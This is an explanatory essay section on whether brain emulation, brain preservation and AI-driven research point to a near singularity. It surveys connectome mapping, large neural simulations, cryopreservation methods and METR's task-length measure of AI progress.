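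Tesla's Optimus robots are not yet doing productive work. The first ones from the Fremont line go to the Optimus Academy to collect training data, and Tesla will use them in its own factories only later, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026).

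## What do large brain simulations show?

Whole brain emulation is a proposal to copy a particular brain in enough detail that a computer could do what that brain does. Researchers would scan the brain's neurons and the connections between them, then build a computer model from the scan and run it. In principle, emulating a human brain would give a machine human intelligence even if nobody understood how intelligence works. Journalists occasionally report that a computer holds the brain of a fly or a mouse, and some readers take these reports as signs that the singularity is near.

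### How the copying would work

Most later work refers to the plan in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008). A laboratory would preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice with a microscope. Software would trace every neuron's branches from slice to slice, find the synapses (the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another) and estimate from the images how strongly each synapse acts. A computer would then calculate how all the neurons affect one another from moment to moment, with a simulated body and surroundings to supply sensations and carry out movements. At each stage, researchers would check their results against living animals.

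People emulating a brain would need to know what its parts are and how each responds to signals, but not why a region has the structure it has. This only works if there is a level of detail below which everything can be ignored. A program that imitates an old games console copies the console's bits and ignores the electric currents underneath, because small changes in a current don't change a bit. Turbulent air has no such cut-off, since tiny eddies can alter large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation may be impossible if brains are like turbulent air in this way. Most people at the workshop expected a cut-off somewhere between the firing of whole neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them.

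An emulation in this sense differs from a simulation, which only has to produce similar results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style very well, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions. An emulation of the diarist's brain would either remember the event or report that it didn't.

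### Fast minds and copied minds

An emulation of an ordinary person would not be an ultraintelligent machine in Good's sense, but people could copy it and run it on faster computers. An emulation that ran a thousand times as fast as a brain would finish forty years of work in about two weeks, and a company with one emulated chip designer could make a million copies. If the copies designed better chips for themselves to run on, something like Good's intelligence explosion could follow.

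Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that the economic impact of copyable brains "could be immense". Hanson worked out the consequences in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. He imagined emulated workers, or "ems", typically running at about a thousand times human speed, in an economy that doubles every month or so. His scenario requires emulation to arrive before other kinds of AI can do most human jobs, which looks less likely in 2026 than it did in 2016.

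Brain research could also bring the singularity closer without producing a complete copy of a brain, if engineers learned from it how to build better AI, as Kurzweil expected.

### Simulating many neurons

News reports often confuse three achievements: simulating a very large number of neurons, mapping an animal's real wiring, and reproducing its behavior. A team can do any one of these without the other two.

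The number of neurons in a simulation depends mainly on the size of the computer. In 2013, Japanese and German researchers used Japan's K computer to simulate 1.73 billion neurons, about 2% of the number in a human brain. The simulated neurons were very simple and randomly connected. The researchers were testing whether their software could handle a network that large, and did not expect it to see or think.

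More recent models use biological data. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran a model of 32 areas of a macaque monkey's cortex that deal mostly with vision. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle announced a model of a mouse's whole cortex, divided into 86 regions and run on the Fugaku supercomputer.

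| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Computing time per simulated second | Wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 40 minutes | Random |
| Macaque cortex, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24 billion | About 15 seconds | Typical of the species |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | Nearly 10 million | 26 billion | About 32 seconds | Typical of the species |

The Fugaku model has far fewer neurons than the K computer's, but each is much more realistic. The program divides each neuron's branches into many compartments and calculates the electrical state of each compartment, according to *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025). The researchers took the cell types and the connections between regions from databases of many mice, so the wiring is typical of mice but doesn't match any one animal. The Allen Institute says the model simulates a cortex at rest. The team did not show that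 it could recognise a smell or find its way through a maze. In a news release quoted by GeekWire, Anton Arkhipov, who led the American side, called the run "a technical milestone", which is a fair description.

Golosio and colleagues checked their macaque model mainly against an earlier version of the same software. The two versions produced compatible firing patterns, which shows that the new code works but doesn't show that the model behaves like a real monkey's brain.

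Futurism reported that researchers had demonstrated a network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, roughly the scale of the human cortex, on JUPITER, a German supercomputer. In the paper by Golosio and colleagues, those numbers are a projection. The largest simulations they ran had about 230 million neurons, just over 1% of the reported number, with 225,000 on each of 1,024 graphics chips in Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. For larger networks, they had four chips each build a small share of the network and measured how much memory and time that took, without simulating any activity.

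Markus Diesmann, one of the team, has said that large networks can do things that small ones can't. That may be true of brains too, but a brain-sized network with the wrong connections is not a brain, just as several billion transistors connected at random are not a computer.

### Markram's promise

The best-known forecast in this field came from the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005. At a TED conference in Oxford in July 2009, he said his team could build a human brain in ten years. The Human Brain Project, which he led at first, began in 2013 as one of the European Union's largest research programmes. By the following year, about 750 neuroscientists had signed an open letter attacking it, and it ended in 2023 without having simulated a human brain, as *The fly in the digital machine* (2026) recounts. That article gives its funding as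 $1 billion, close to the sum announced at the start, but the project spent about €600 million, much of it on databases and computing services for other researchers.

Blue Brain produced detailed models of small pieces of rat cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the latest major one, published in 2024, which has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Its builders had no wiring map to copy, so they filled a virtual block of tissue with 60 types of neuron at realistic densities, connected branches that came close together, and removed connections until the totals matched measurements from real tissue. When they simulated the movement of a whisker, the model's activity over the next few milliseconds resembled that of a living animal. But they meant to model a different part of the cortex from the one that mainly handles whiskers, so the comparison was partly with the wrong tissue.

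Fifteen years after Markram's forecast, the model had about one neuron for every 20,000 in a human brain, and its builders had estimated the connections. Markram had plenty of money and some of the fastest computers in Europe, but he lacked the data on real brains, which a bigger computer could not supply.

### Mapping real wiring

The first complete wiring map, or connectome, was of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published it in 1986 after about 15 years of work. Their computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, couldn't handle the task, so they traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed microscope images. They also had to combine images from five worms.

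In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. AI software did most of the tracing, and people spent the equivalent of 33 years of full-time work correcting it. Zanichelli and colleagues report that an earlier team needed 11.2 hours of human work per neuron in 2018. FlyWire had reduced this to 19 minutes by 2021. Researchers have since mapped a male fly's entire central nervous system, which has about 166,000 neurons.

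The largest dense map of mouse brain tissue comes from MICrONS, an American project that imaged a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex. The volume contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, nearly as many neurons as a fly's brain but ten times as many synapses. It has about 4,400 synapses per neuron, compared with roughly 2,600 in the Fugaku model, which suggests that even the most detailed simulation of a mouse's cortex has too few connections. Before killing the mouse, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons, so they can compare what many cells did with how they connect. By January 2025, people had checked and corrected about 1,700 of the long fibres that carry signals away from the neurons.

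That cubic millimetre is about 0.2% of a mouse's brain. The largest comparable piece of human brain has the same volume, less than a millionth of a whole human brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

### Reproducing what an animal does

In 2012, Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo in Canada presented Spaun, a simulation of 2.5 million neurons that could do more than any of the larger simulations. It recognised handwritten digits, remembered lists, completed simple number patterns and wrote the answers with a simulated arm. One second of activity took about two and a half hours to compute. Eliasmith's group decided what each group of neurons should do and calculated the connections needed, rather than copying the wiring from a brain. Spaun showed that spiking neurons can perform these tasks, but nobody has mapped the connections that people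 use to perform them.

Models of the fruit fly are more relevant to emulation because they use a real animal's wiring. Philip Shiu and colleagues built one in 2024 from more than 127,000 neurons in the FlyWire map. Every simulated neuron works the same way, adding up incoming signals, which slowly leak away, and firing when the total passes a threshold. The researchers adjusted only one number, the strength assigned to every synapse, so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons would strongly drive a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts.

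They then activated other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies, including some experiments that switched particular neurons on or off. The model's predictions were correct in 91% of 164 comparisons, all about feeding or cleaning the antennae. The model has only one adjustable number, so it could hardly have been tuned to fit so many results, and its accuracy must come mostly from the wiring. But its neurons are silent until someone activates them, unlike those of a living fly, and it leaves out most of the chemical signals that change a fly's state, for example when the fly is hungry.

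Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system the same year. They took the connections from microscope data and trained the remaining parameters so that the network could detect movement in clips from an animated film. They didn't train individual neurons to behave like those in a fly, but many responded to light or dark edges, or to one direction of movement, as the same types do in real flies. The match depended on having the right connections. Results like these suggest that a wiring map contains a lot of usable information about small circuits with a well-defined function.

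### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly. A co-founder, Wissner-Gross, whose newsletter lists signs of the singularity, described the video as the first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the model had 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses and controlled a body in a physics simulator. A couple of days later, the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, appeared to confirm on X that it had uploaded a fruit fly, according to Carboncopies, a foundation that supports research on brain emulation. The posts drew millions of views.

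Eon was more modest in its technical description, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), where it called the fly "very much a work-in-progress" and credited the FlyWire map and earlier brain models, including Lappalainen's. Eon's new work was connecting existing models of the brain and the body.

Critics focused on that connection. A real fly's brain sends fairly general commands to its nerve cord, the equivalent of our spinal cord, which turns them into detailed movements of the six legs. In *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, Preserving Hope, which would like brain emulation to succeed, pointed out that Eon's system seemed to have no model of the nerve cord and asked how the brain could be controlling the body without one. It also asked whether the model showed known signs of working memory, such as the patch of activity that moves around a ring of neurons as a fly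 turns.

*The digital sphinx*, a paper intended to counter Eon's claims, connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body through an artificial neural network. After trial-and-error training to produce a walking fly's leg movements, the network made the body walk. Worms have no legs, so the skill must have come from the training. Because a wrong brain model with a well-trained connection can produce the same video as a correct one, a video of a walking fly is almost no evidence that the brain model is correct (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

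Shiu's 164 comparisons are better evidence, because most wrong models would have failed many of them. But Shiu and Arkhipov both helped write the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which describes their own models favourably.

### What the worm's wiring leaves out

Researchers have had the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans for forty years, and any laptop could simulate its 302 neurons, but they still have no emulation that the field accepts as complete. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a virtual worm that can crawl but can't yet do everything a real worm does, such as learn from experience. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the simulated neurons to the body but not back.

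One reason is that a map of connections doesn't show how strong each synapse is or how each neuron responds to a given input. Researchers don't know this for most of the worm's synapses and neurons. The neurons are tiny, and measuring their electrical properties directly requires cutting open the worm's tough skin and holding it still, so researchers have done this for only a few. Many of the neurons also send smoothly varying signals instead of the all-or-nothing spikes that are common in other animals.

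Some signals don't use the mapped connections. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can drift between cells and change the cells' behavior for seconds or hours. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring map did not predict, partly because of molecules released outside the synapses. Two genetically identical worms of the same age can also differ in as many as 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections, although they behave much alike.

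Recordings of whole nervous systems could fill some of these gaps, but they are short and incomplete. One of the better data sets covers about 150 neurons in the heads of about 60 freely moving worms, for 16 minutes per worm. Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict the worms' neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate, from how fast errors fell as data increased, that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

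Progress has picked up. BAAIWorm, a Chinese model from 2024, connects 136 detailed neurons to a simulated body that sends sensory signals back, and the simulated worm moves towards food in a realistic zigzag. There are also reasons not to conclude too much from forty years without a complete emulation. The tools for switching worm neurons on with light date only from 2005, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The worm may also be unusually hard to emulate because it relies so heavily on signals outside its synapses. The success of Shiu's model suggests that a fly's wiring reveals more about its behaviour than a worm's does.

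Still, the worm shows that emulating a brain takes more than a connectome and enough computing power. A human emulation would also need all the missing measurements, and researchers can't activate the neurons in a living person's brain one at a time. They would have to learn in small animals how to infer what a synapse does from its appearance or the molecules it contains, then hope that the same rules apply to people.

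### From a fly to a human

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 620,000 times as many as a fly's, so going from a fly connectome to a human one would take a little over 19 doublings. Going from the worm's 302 neurons to the fly's 139,000 took nearly nine doublings over 38 years. At that average pace, a human connectome would be finished early in the next century. Finishing one by 2036 would require the largest complete map to double in size about every seven and a half months from 2024.

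Imaging a human brain also takes more work than its number of neurons suggests, because microscopes have to image the whole volume of tissue. A human brain has about 30 million times the volume of a fly's. Volume differs by more than neuron count does because human neurons are bigger and further apart. The table uses the volumes and data estimates of Zanichelli and colleagues, who assume that each point in the image is 10 nanometres across.

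| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume | Image data | Wiring mapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 139,000 | 0.04 mm³ | 80 terabytes | All |
| Mouse | 70 million | 420–460 mm³ | 1 million terabytes | About 0.2% |
| Human | 86 billion | 1.2 million mm³ | 2–2.8 billion terabytes | Less than 0.0001% |

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm's map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money and that recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse's brain would cost $7 billion and mapping a human brain $8.6 trillion. Both sums are probably too low, since a mammal's neurons are larger and have more connections than a fish larva's. To map a human brain for $10 billion, about what the Large Hadron Collider and its experiments cost, the price per neuron would have to fall to about 12 cents. That is a further 860-fold reduction, compared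 with a 165-fold reduction over the past four decades or so.

Imaging takes a long time too. An American project plans to spend five years imaging up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain with two microscopes that each use 91 electron beams at once. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 such microscopes. A human brain has more than 2,500 times the volume, so imaging one in the same time would take over 100,000 microscopes.

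New methods may change these calculations. Some laboratories now soak brain tissue in a gel that swells to many times its original size, which makes individual synapses visible under ordinary light microscopes. Others give each neuron its own combination of marker proteins, which helps software match up fragments of the same neuron. In one demonstration, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate. Sandberg and Bostrom thought more funding would speed up scanning, because laboratories could buy more microscopes, but would do less to fill gaps in basic neuroscience.

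Of the things needed to simulate a brain, computer hardware is the closest to being ready. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running a fairly simple model of a mouse's brain takes about 10^14 calculations per second, which one modern graphics chip can manage. They estimate that it also takes one or two terabytes of memory, several times more than such a chip holds. Memory and the speed of communication between chips are now bigger obstacles than computing speed.

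By these standards, Eon's announced aim of emulating a mouse's brain within two years is not credible. *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* says "ambitious" is a generous description of the timeline. The largest mapping projects now under way aim to cover only 2 or 3% of a mouse brain, so nobody will have mapped a whole one by March 2028. Eon could build a model with 70 million neurons and estimated connections, but Blue Brain and the Fugaku team have already built smaller models of this kind, and neither claims to have emulated a mouse's brain.

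### Has the expected wait become shorter?

Connectomics has advanced faster than many neuroscientists expected, and the fly models are a success. Both make it more likely that human brain emulation is possible. They hardly change the chance of a singularity by 2036, because the roadmap lists emulations of an invertebrate, a small mammal and a large mammal before a human, and nobody has convincingly completed any of these steps. Cheaper microscopes and better image software would probably have produced a fly connectome in the 2020s whether or not a singularity was near.

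In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom considered emulation easier to plan for than AI, because emulation had a well-defined goal and AI researchers had no clear measure of how far they had to go. They listed AI overtaking emulation as a risk to their forecasts. AI has since overtaken emulation without using a wiring map of any animal's brain, so slow progress in brain simulation is almost no evidence against a singularity that comes through AI.

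AI now helps brain research more than brain research helps AI. Software that learned to trace neurons from examples accounts for much of the fall in the cost of connectomes. If AI systems became far better than people at science, they might make emulating a human brain practical within years, although someone would still have to build the microscopes and slice the tissue. Emulation would then be a result of an intelligence explosion, so it could not serve as an early sign of one.

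AI engineers could still learn something valuable from brains, since even a fly can learn continually, which present AI systems cannot. But a connectome is a snapshot, and Shiu's model keeps its synapse strengths fixed, so neither shows how a brain changes as it learns. To study that, researchers would need brain maps of animals before and after learning, or a good theory of how synapses change, and they have little such data so far for any species.

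Sandberg and Bostrom proposed training an animal before scanning its brain, then checking whether the emulation retained the training. This test would be much harder to pass than making a virtual fly walk. Flies can learn to avoid a smell paired with an electric shock. One laboratory could train some flies to avoid one smell and some to avoid another, and a second laboratory could scan and model their brains without knowing which smell each fly had learned to avoid. If the models avoided the right smells, the second laboratory would have recovered individual memories from dead tissue. That would be strong evidence that brain emulation works and a reason to expect a human emulation sooner, though still not by 2036.

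## What does brain preservation show?

Emulating a person's brain would start with preserving it well enough to scan. Neuroscientists have long preserved small pieces of brain for the microscope. Since the 1960s, others have tried to preserve whole brains or bodies for customers who hope that a later technology will repair them or copy them into a computer. Altman joined a waiting list for such a service in 2018, eight years before he declared that we were in the singularity. "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud," he told *MIT Technology Review*, a remark that Formosa Deportiva's *Afterlife* repeats.

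Brain preservation has improved a lot in the past decade, but that does little to make preserved brains usable sooner.

### Ice and glass

Cold preserves tissue because it slows chemical reactions. Song and Dever's *Brain Freeze* gives the rule of thumb that reaction rates halve with every 10 °C drop. By that rule, a brain in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C would take about 28,000 years to decay as much as it does in one day at body temperature.

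The damage happens during cooling, when water turns to ice and the crystals crush or displace cells. *Honey I Shrunk the Brain*, a review of a 2026 preprint by Greg Fahy and colleagues at the company 21st Century Medicine, describes rabbit brains that the team filled with glycerol and froze slowly. Large ice cavities badly distorted the tissue.

Vitrification cools tissue without forming ice. Technicians replace the blood with cryoprotectants, solvents that, like antifreeze, stop water molecules from lining up into crystals. If the tissue contains enough cryoprotectant and cools fast enough, it becomes a glass, a solid whose molecules keep the disordered arrangement they had in the liquid.

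Because the brain's blood vessels have a tightly sealed lining, water leaves the brain faster than cryoprotectants enter. The brain loses half its weight or more and pulls away from the skull. Microscopists can still see synapses in the shrunken tissue, but they can't follow the thin branches between them. Fahy's team diluted the cryoprotectant before examining the rabbit brains. Moderate dilution made the neurons look more normal, but further dilution made some of them burst. The team says it has solved this problem but has not yet published the data.

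The preprint also covers samples from a 73-year-old cancer patient who donated his brain. He had been short of oxygen for two days before he died, and technicians didn't begin pumping in cryoprotectant until three hours after his death. After four years in liquid nitrogen, the samples had no obvious ice damage, and the cells regained their usual shapes when the researchers partly rehydrated them. The researchers examined the rehydrated samples only with a light microscope, which is too coarse to show whether the connections had survived.

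### Fixing the brain before cooling it

In 2015 Fahy and Aurelia Song, who then published as Robert McIntyre, described aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, a method that avoids the shrinkage. Pumps wash out the blood and push glutaraldehyde, a chemical used in embalming, through the brain's blood vessels. It enters the cells and bonds neighbouring proteins together. Within two minutes, a cell's contents become a gel that holds almost everything in place, according to *Why Do I Believe Preserving Structure Is Enough*, an essay from Nectome, the company Song later co-founded. Because the structure is now stable, technicians can take hours to add the cryoprotectants before they cool the brain until it turns to glass.

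Glutaraldehyde is poisonous, and nobody knows how to undo its bonds throughout a brain. The Brain Preservation Foundation, a non-profit that promotes research on the subject, said in its *Large Mammal BPF Prize Winning Announcement* (2018) that the result is "a very, very dead brain". Its president, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, calls the method "cryonics for uploaders". Cryonics is the storage of dead people in the hope of reviving them. Many cryonicists want to repair the original brain instead, which Biostasis' *Cryonics is not Mind Uploading* describes as the more conservative aim. This gives them a reason to avoid fixatives.

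### What the prize judges inspected

The foundation set up a prize in 2010 for preserving all the synaptic connections in a mammal's brain by a method that should last more than a century. Song and Fahy won the small-mammal prize, which Gizmodo reported as $26,735, with a rabbit brain in February 2016. They won the $80,000 large-mammal prize with a pig brain in March 2018.

At the laboratory in California, Hayworth watched the pig brain come out of storage, solid at −135 °C, and warm to room temperature. He saw the staff cut it into blocks and then thin slices, and found no sign of ice damage. He took prepared slices away and imaged one spot in each of four slices, chosen more or less at random, in three dimensions with an electron microscope. According to the foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images*, the synapses looked as good as those in ordinary laboratory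 samples and the neurons' branches seemed traceable. The main flaw was some abnormal clumps of fat inside cells, which did not seem to affect tracing.

The published volumes total less than a ten-thousandth of a cubic millimetre, roughly a billionth of a pig's brain. If a tenth of the brain had been badly preserved, there would be about a two-in-three chance that four random samples all missed it. Hayworth's search by eye for larger damage, and images of several other spots, make it less likely that such a region was missed.

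The judges tested only whether the brain's structure had survived. Nobody had trained the pig, so there was no particular memory to look for, and nobody could have found one in the preserved brain. The judges also had to accept, without testing it, that the brain could be stored for a hundred years. The foundation itself said that one laboratory success was not enough to justify offering the method to patients.

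### Fourteen minutes

Nectome was less cautious. In 2018 it took refundable $10,000 deposits from about 25 people, including Altman, for a procedure that its creators called "100 percent fatal", according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Among 25 People on Waitlist for 'Fatal' Brain Preservation*. The company planned to connect terminally ill people to the pumps while they were still alive. The law doesn't allow that, so it spent years adapting the method to start after legal death.

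A preprint published in March 2026 describes a new version of a brain preservation method. It is meant for people who choose physician-assisted death, because a team can be ready in the room when the heart stops. In pigs, the researchers found that they had about 14 minutes after the heart stopped to start washing out the blood. According to the abstract, reprinted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*, brains preserved this way were traceable throughout.

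Nectome also proposes storage at about −35 °C, which is much cheaper than liquid nitrogen. Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026) reports the team's estimate that key molecules might degrade by only 0.1% in 6,000 years. The team calculated this figure from chemistry, and the preprint had not been peer reviewed.

A limit of 14 minutes excludes almost everyone who dies unexpectedly. Song has said that the best human brain she had preserved, starting about 90 minutes after death, was too damaged to trace. *Afterlife* reports that about half a dozen companies offer to preserve brains or bodies, but that Nectome still doesn't provide the service Altman signed up for.

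Sparks Brain Preservation, a non-profit organisation in Salem, Oregon, fixes brains with aldehydes after ordinary deaths. Apex Neuroscience, a research group also in Salem, has studied how to store such brains in a freezer. In *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*, Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026) soaked three donated human brains in fixative and then in increasingly strong cryoprotectant, and tracked its spread with CT scans. The cryoprotectant took about nine months to spread evenly through a whole brain. In a first trial with pieces of dog brain, ice formed in the white matter because the researchers had not waited long enough. A slower trial preserved the cells' fine structure.

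The method would suit a brain bank that wants to keep rare specimens. It is a weaker basis for preserving a person, because two of the human donors had been dead for about two days and the third for nearly five days before fixation began. The microscope images came from dogs whose brains received fixative within about 90 minutes of death.

### Tissue that worked again

Glutaraldehyde rules out biological revival, so anyone attempting revival has to vitrify living tissue and then restore its function. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) did this with slices of mouse hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form memories. The slices were about a third of a millimetre thick and were kept in a glassy state for up to a week.

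After rewarming, the neurons fired and passed signals to one another. They also showed long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a synapse after intense use, which many neuroscientists consider a basis of learning. A burst of stimulation strengthened one type of synapse by 38% in the rewarmed slices, compared with 58% in fresh slices. With only seven or eight slices in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

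The team then vitrified whole mouse brains inside the skull, rewarmed them and cut slices from them. About one attempt in three gave slices that worked. No whole brain resumed activity, no mouse woke up, and even successful slices last only 10 to 15 hours. German and colleagues warn against assuming the method will extend to large organs. Thin slices cooled at about 130 °C per second, but whole mouse brains cooled at only about 2.5 °C per second, and a human brain is far larger. The warning also applies to current cryonics, since the mice had not suffered the damage that surrounds an ordinary death.

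So the method that can preserve a large brain's wiring kills every cell, while the one that lets cells recover has worked only in pieces of a small brain. Results are better in smaller nervous systems: *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes an experiment in which *C. elegans* worms kept a learned behaviour after vitrification and revival. Unlike the mouse study, this experiment tested memory directly, but one of the essay's authors ran it and no other laboratory has repeated it.

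### Is the memory still there?

In September 2015, Michael Hendricks, a McGill University neuroscientist who studies worms, argued in *MIT Technology Review* against the idea that preserved brains could be revived or simulated. Merkle's *Does Cryonics Offer False Hope?* quotes him as calling this "an abjectly false hope" and saying that the technology to read the information back out of dead tissue "does not yet exist even in principle". In a passage quoted under Ruzeil's *MIT Technology Review - Michael Hendricks opinion on Cryonics* (2015), Hendricks used the worm as evidence, writing that even its full connectome "lacks most of the information necessary" to simulate its mind.

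Merkle, a computer scientist who supports cryonics, complained that Hendricks gave no references. But Hendricks was right about the worm's connectome, and his doubts about the frozen tissue of 2015 have held up fairly well, since Fahy's team still can't show traceable wiring in a vitrified brain. However, a preserved brain contains much that a wiring map leaves out. Researchers routinely use antibodies to find particular proteins in fixed tissue, and the Nectome essay cites a study that located 62 kinds of protein in synapses. If a synapse's strength depends on which proteins it contains and how many, the information about its strength may have survived, even though no map yet includes it.

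The essay also describes operations in which surgeons cool a patient until the heart stops and the brain shows no measurable electrical activity. Between 2017 and 2021, more than 7,000 Americans had surgery with this kind of cooling, though some were cooled less. Patients generally wake with their memories, so long-term memory must be stored in something that persists without continuous electrical activity. But the patients' cells were still alive, so memory could depend on a feature of living cells that fixation destroys.

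In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed neuroscientists, contacting people who had published on the physical traces of memory or were listed in the abstracts of a computational neuroscience conference. Their emails reached roughly 4,100 people, of whom 312 responded and 230 finished the survey. About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in neurons' connections and the strength of synapses, but respondents did not agree on how detailed a scan would have to be.

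The survey then asked people to imagine an animal's brain that aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation had preserved perfectly.

| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Could someone in theory decode at least some long-term memories from it? | 41% |
| Could someone in theory build an emulation that reproduced the animal's memories, using recordings only from other members of its species? | 40% |
| The same, with recordings from that animal's own brain cells? | 62% |

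The answers behind the first median clustered around 10% and 75%, so relatively few people held the middle view. The memory specialists were less hopeful than the others, at 30% against 50%, but their group was small and the gap could be chance. Two of the three authors work for organisations that promote or study brain preservation. The invitation didn't mention preservation, which reduces the risk that enthusiasts were keener to reply.

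All these answers concern what is possible in theory. Asked for dates, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of a human emulation by about 2075 and a 50% chance by about 2125. A neuroscientist can therefore think preservation has a fair chance of working and still expect no human emulation by 2036.

### From a preserved pig to a near singularity

An argument from brain preservation to a near singularity depends on several claims, each of which could be false even if the earlier ones were true. The probabilities below are only illustrative. Each assumes that the claims above it are true, so multiplying the probabilities down to a given claim gives the chance that it and all the claims above it are true.

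| Claim | Probability, given those above | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can preserve the structure of a whole human brain | 80% | 80% |
| That structure encodes the person's memories | 60% | 48% |
| Machines could eventually read it across the whole brain | 70% | 34% |
| An emulation built from the reading would work | 60% | 20% |
| All this happens by 2036 | 1% | 0.2% |

The first four claims have a combined probability of one in five, which is fairly high for such a strange idea. Giving the last claim a 1% chance lowers the total to one in 500. Even 1% is arguably too high, given how far researchers are from mapping even a mouse's brain. A single working emulation also would not be a singularity.

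If a laboratory removed all doubt about the first claim by preserving a human brain perfectly, the total would rise from 0.20% to 0.25%. Certainty about all of the first four claims would raise it only to 1%. Better preservation can't make the conclusion much more likely because most of the uncertainty is in the other claims.

Supporters' higher estimates often assume several of the claims. *Will Cryonics Work?*, an essay on Merkle's website, puts the chance of success at 85% or more. But it excludes grim futures and assumes both that the preservation is good and that engineers will develop revival technology "more or less as expected". A reader who overlooks these conditions could mistake the figure for a forecast that revival is coming.

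### Why people pay for it

People who buy preservation expect the technology they need to arrive after their own deaths. A healthy person who was confident of emulation by 2036 would have little reason to buy it, because they could probably wait. *The technical feasibility of cryonics* (Merkle, 1992) describes the frozen patient as travelling to the medicine of the late 21st or 22nd century. The Brain Preservation Foundation wrote in 2018 that uploading might take "decades or even centuries", if it is possible at all. Nectome is planning for storage over thousands of years, far longer than its customers would need if emulation were ten years away.

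Demand for preservation therefore does not show that uploading is close, or even that customers think it likely. The Cryonics Institute in Michigan charges $28,000 to $45,000, and a dying person who put the chance of revival at 5% might still think it worth the price. The institute has been taking customers since 1976, when uploading was not near, and now stores more than 250 people. People have bought preservation for half a century without a singularity, so a few dozen more names on a waiting list are about as likely whether or not one is near (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Altman's refundable $10,000 deposit is fairly weak evidence of what he hopes for.

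Hayworth argues that preservation removes an obstacle to uploading, because someone who dies now would otherwise lose the structure of their brain long before anyone could scan it. He doesn't claim that uploading is near, and his position doesn't depend on a date. He thinks doctors should withhold the method from terminally ill people who want it only if the available science rules out future revival, and he has asked neuroscientists and doctors to debate that openly. His position is reasonable for anyone who finds the survey's 40% believable.

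Good preservation could also help brain scanning, because imaging a whole human brain would take years and the tissue must not decay in that time. But a shortage of well-preserved human brains isn't currently limiting that work. Since long before 2015, laboratories have been able to preserve pieces of brain as large as any they have mapped so far.

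## How fast is AI improving, and is AI itself the cause?

Good's intelligence explosion requires AI systems that speed up the making of better AI systems, but not robots or copied brains. AI companies now use their own models for much of their research, and in autumn 2026, METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic trying to measure the effect. Its findings are the most direct evidence so far on whether a singularity in Good's sense is near, but they rest on benchmark scores, so interpreting them depends on what those scores measure.

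### The length of a task

A benchmark is a standard set of test problems. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains why benchmarks are a poor way to track AI progress over the long term. AI systems soon get top scores on each one, researchers write a harder one, and nobody can compare the new scores with the old. High scores can also mislead. By 2018, language models were beating people on a test of reading comprehension but were still useless for most work.

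METR got round the problem of comparison by ranking tasks according to how long they take a skilled person. Its original study combined three sets of tasks, which ranged from single steps of a few seconds to research problems that experts work on for eight hours. METR then fits a curve to each AI model's results. One way to write such a curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where P is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. METR found that the horizon for 80% success was about a fifth as long as the horizon for 50%, which makes b about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would then have an 80% horizon of two hours. If the curve held that far out, the model would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about three minutes.

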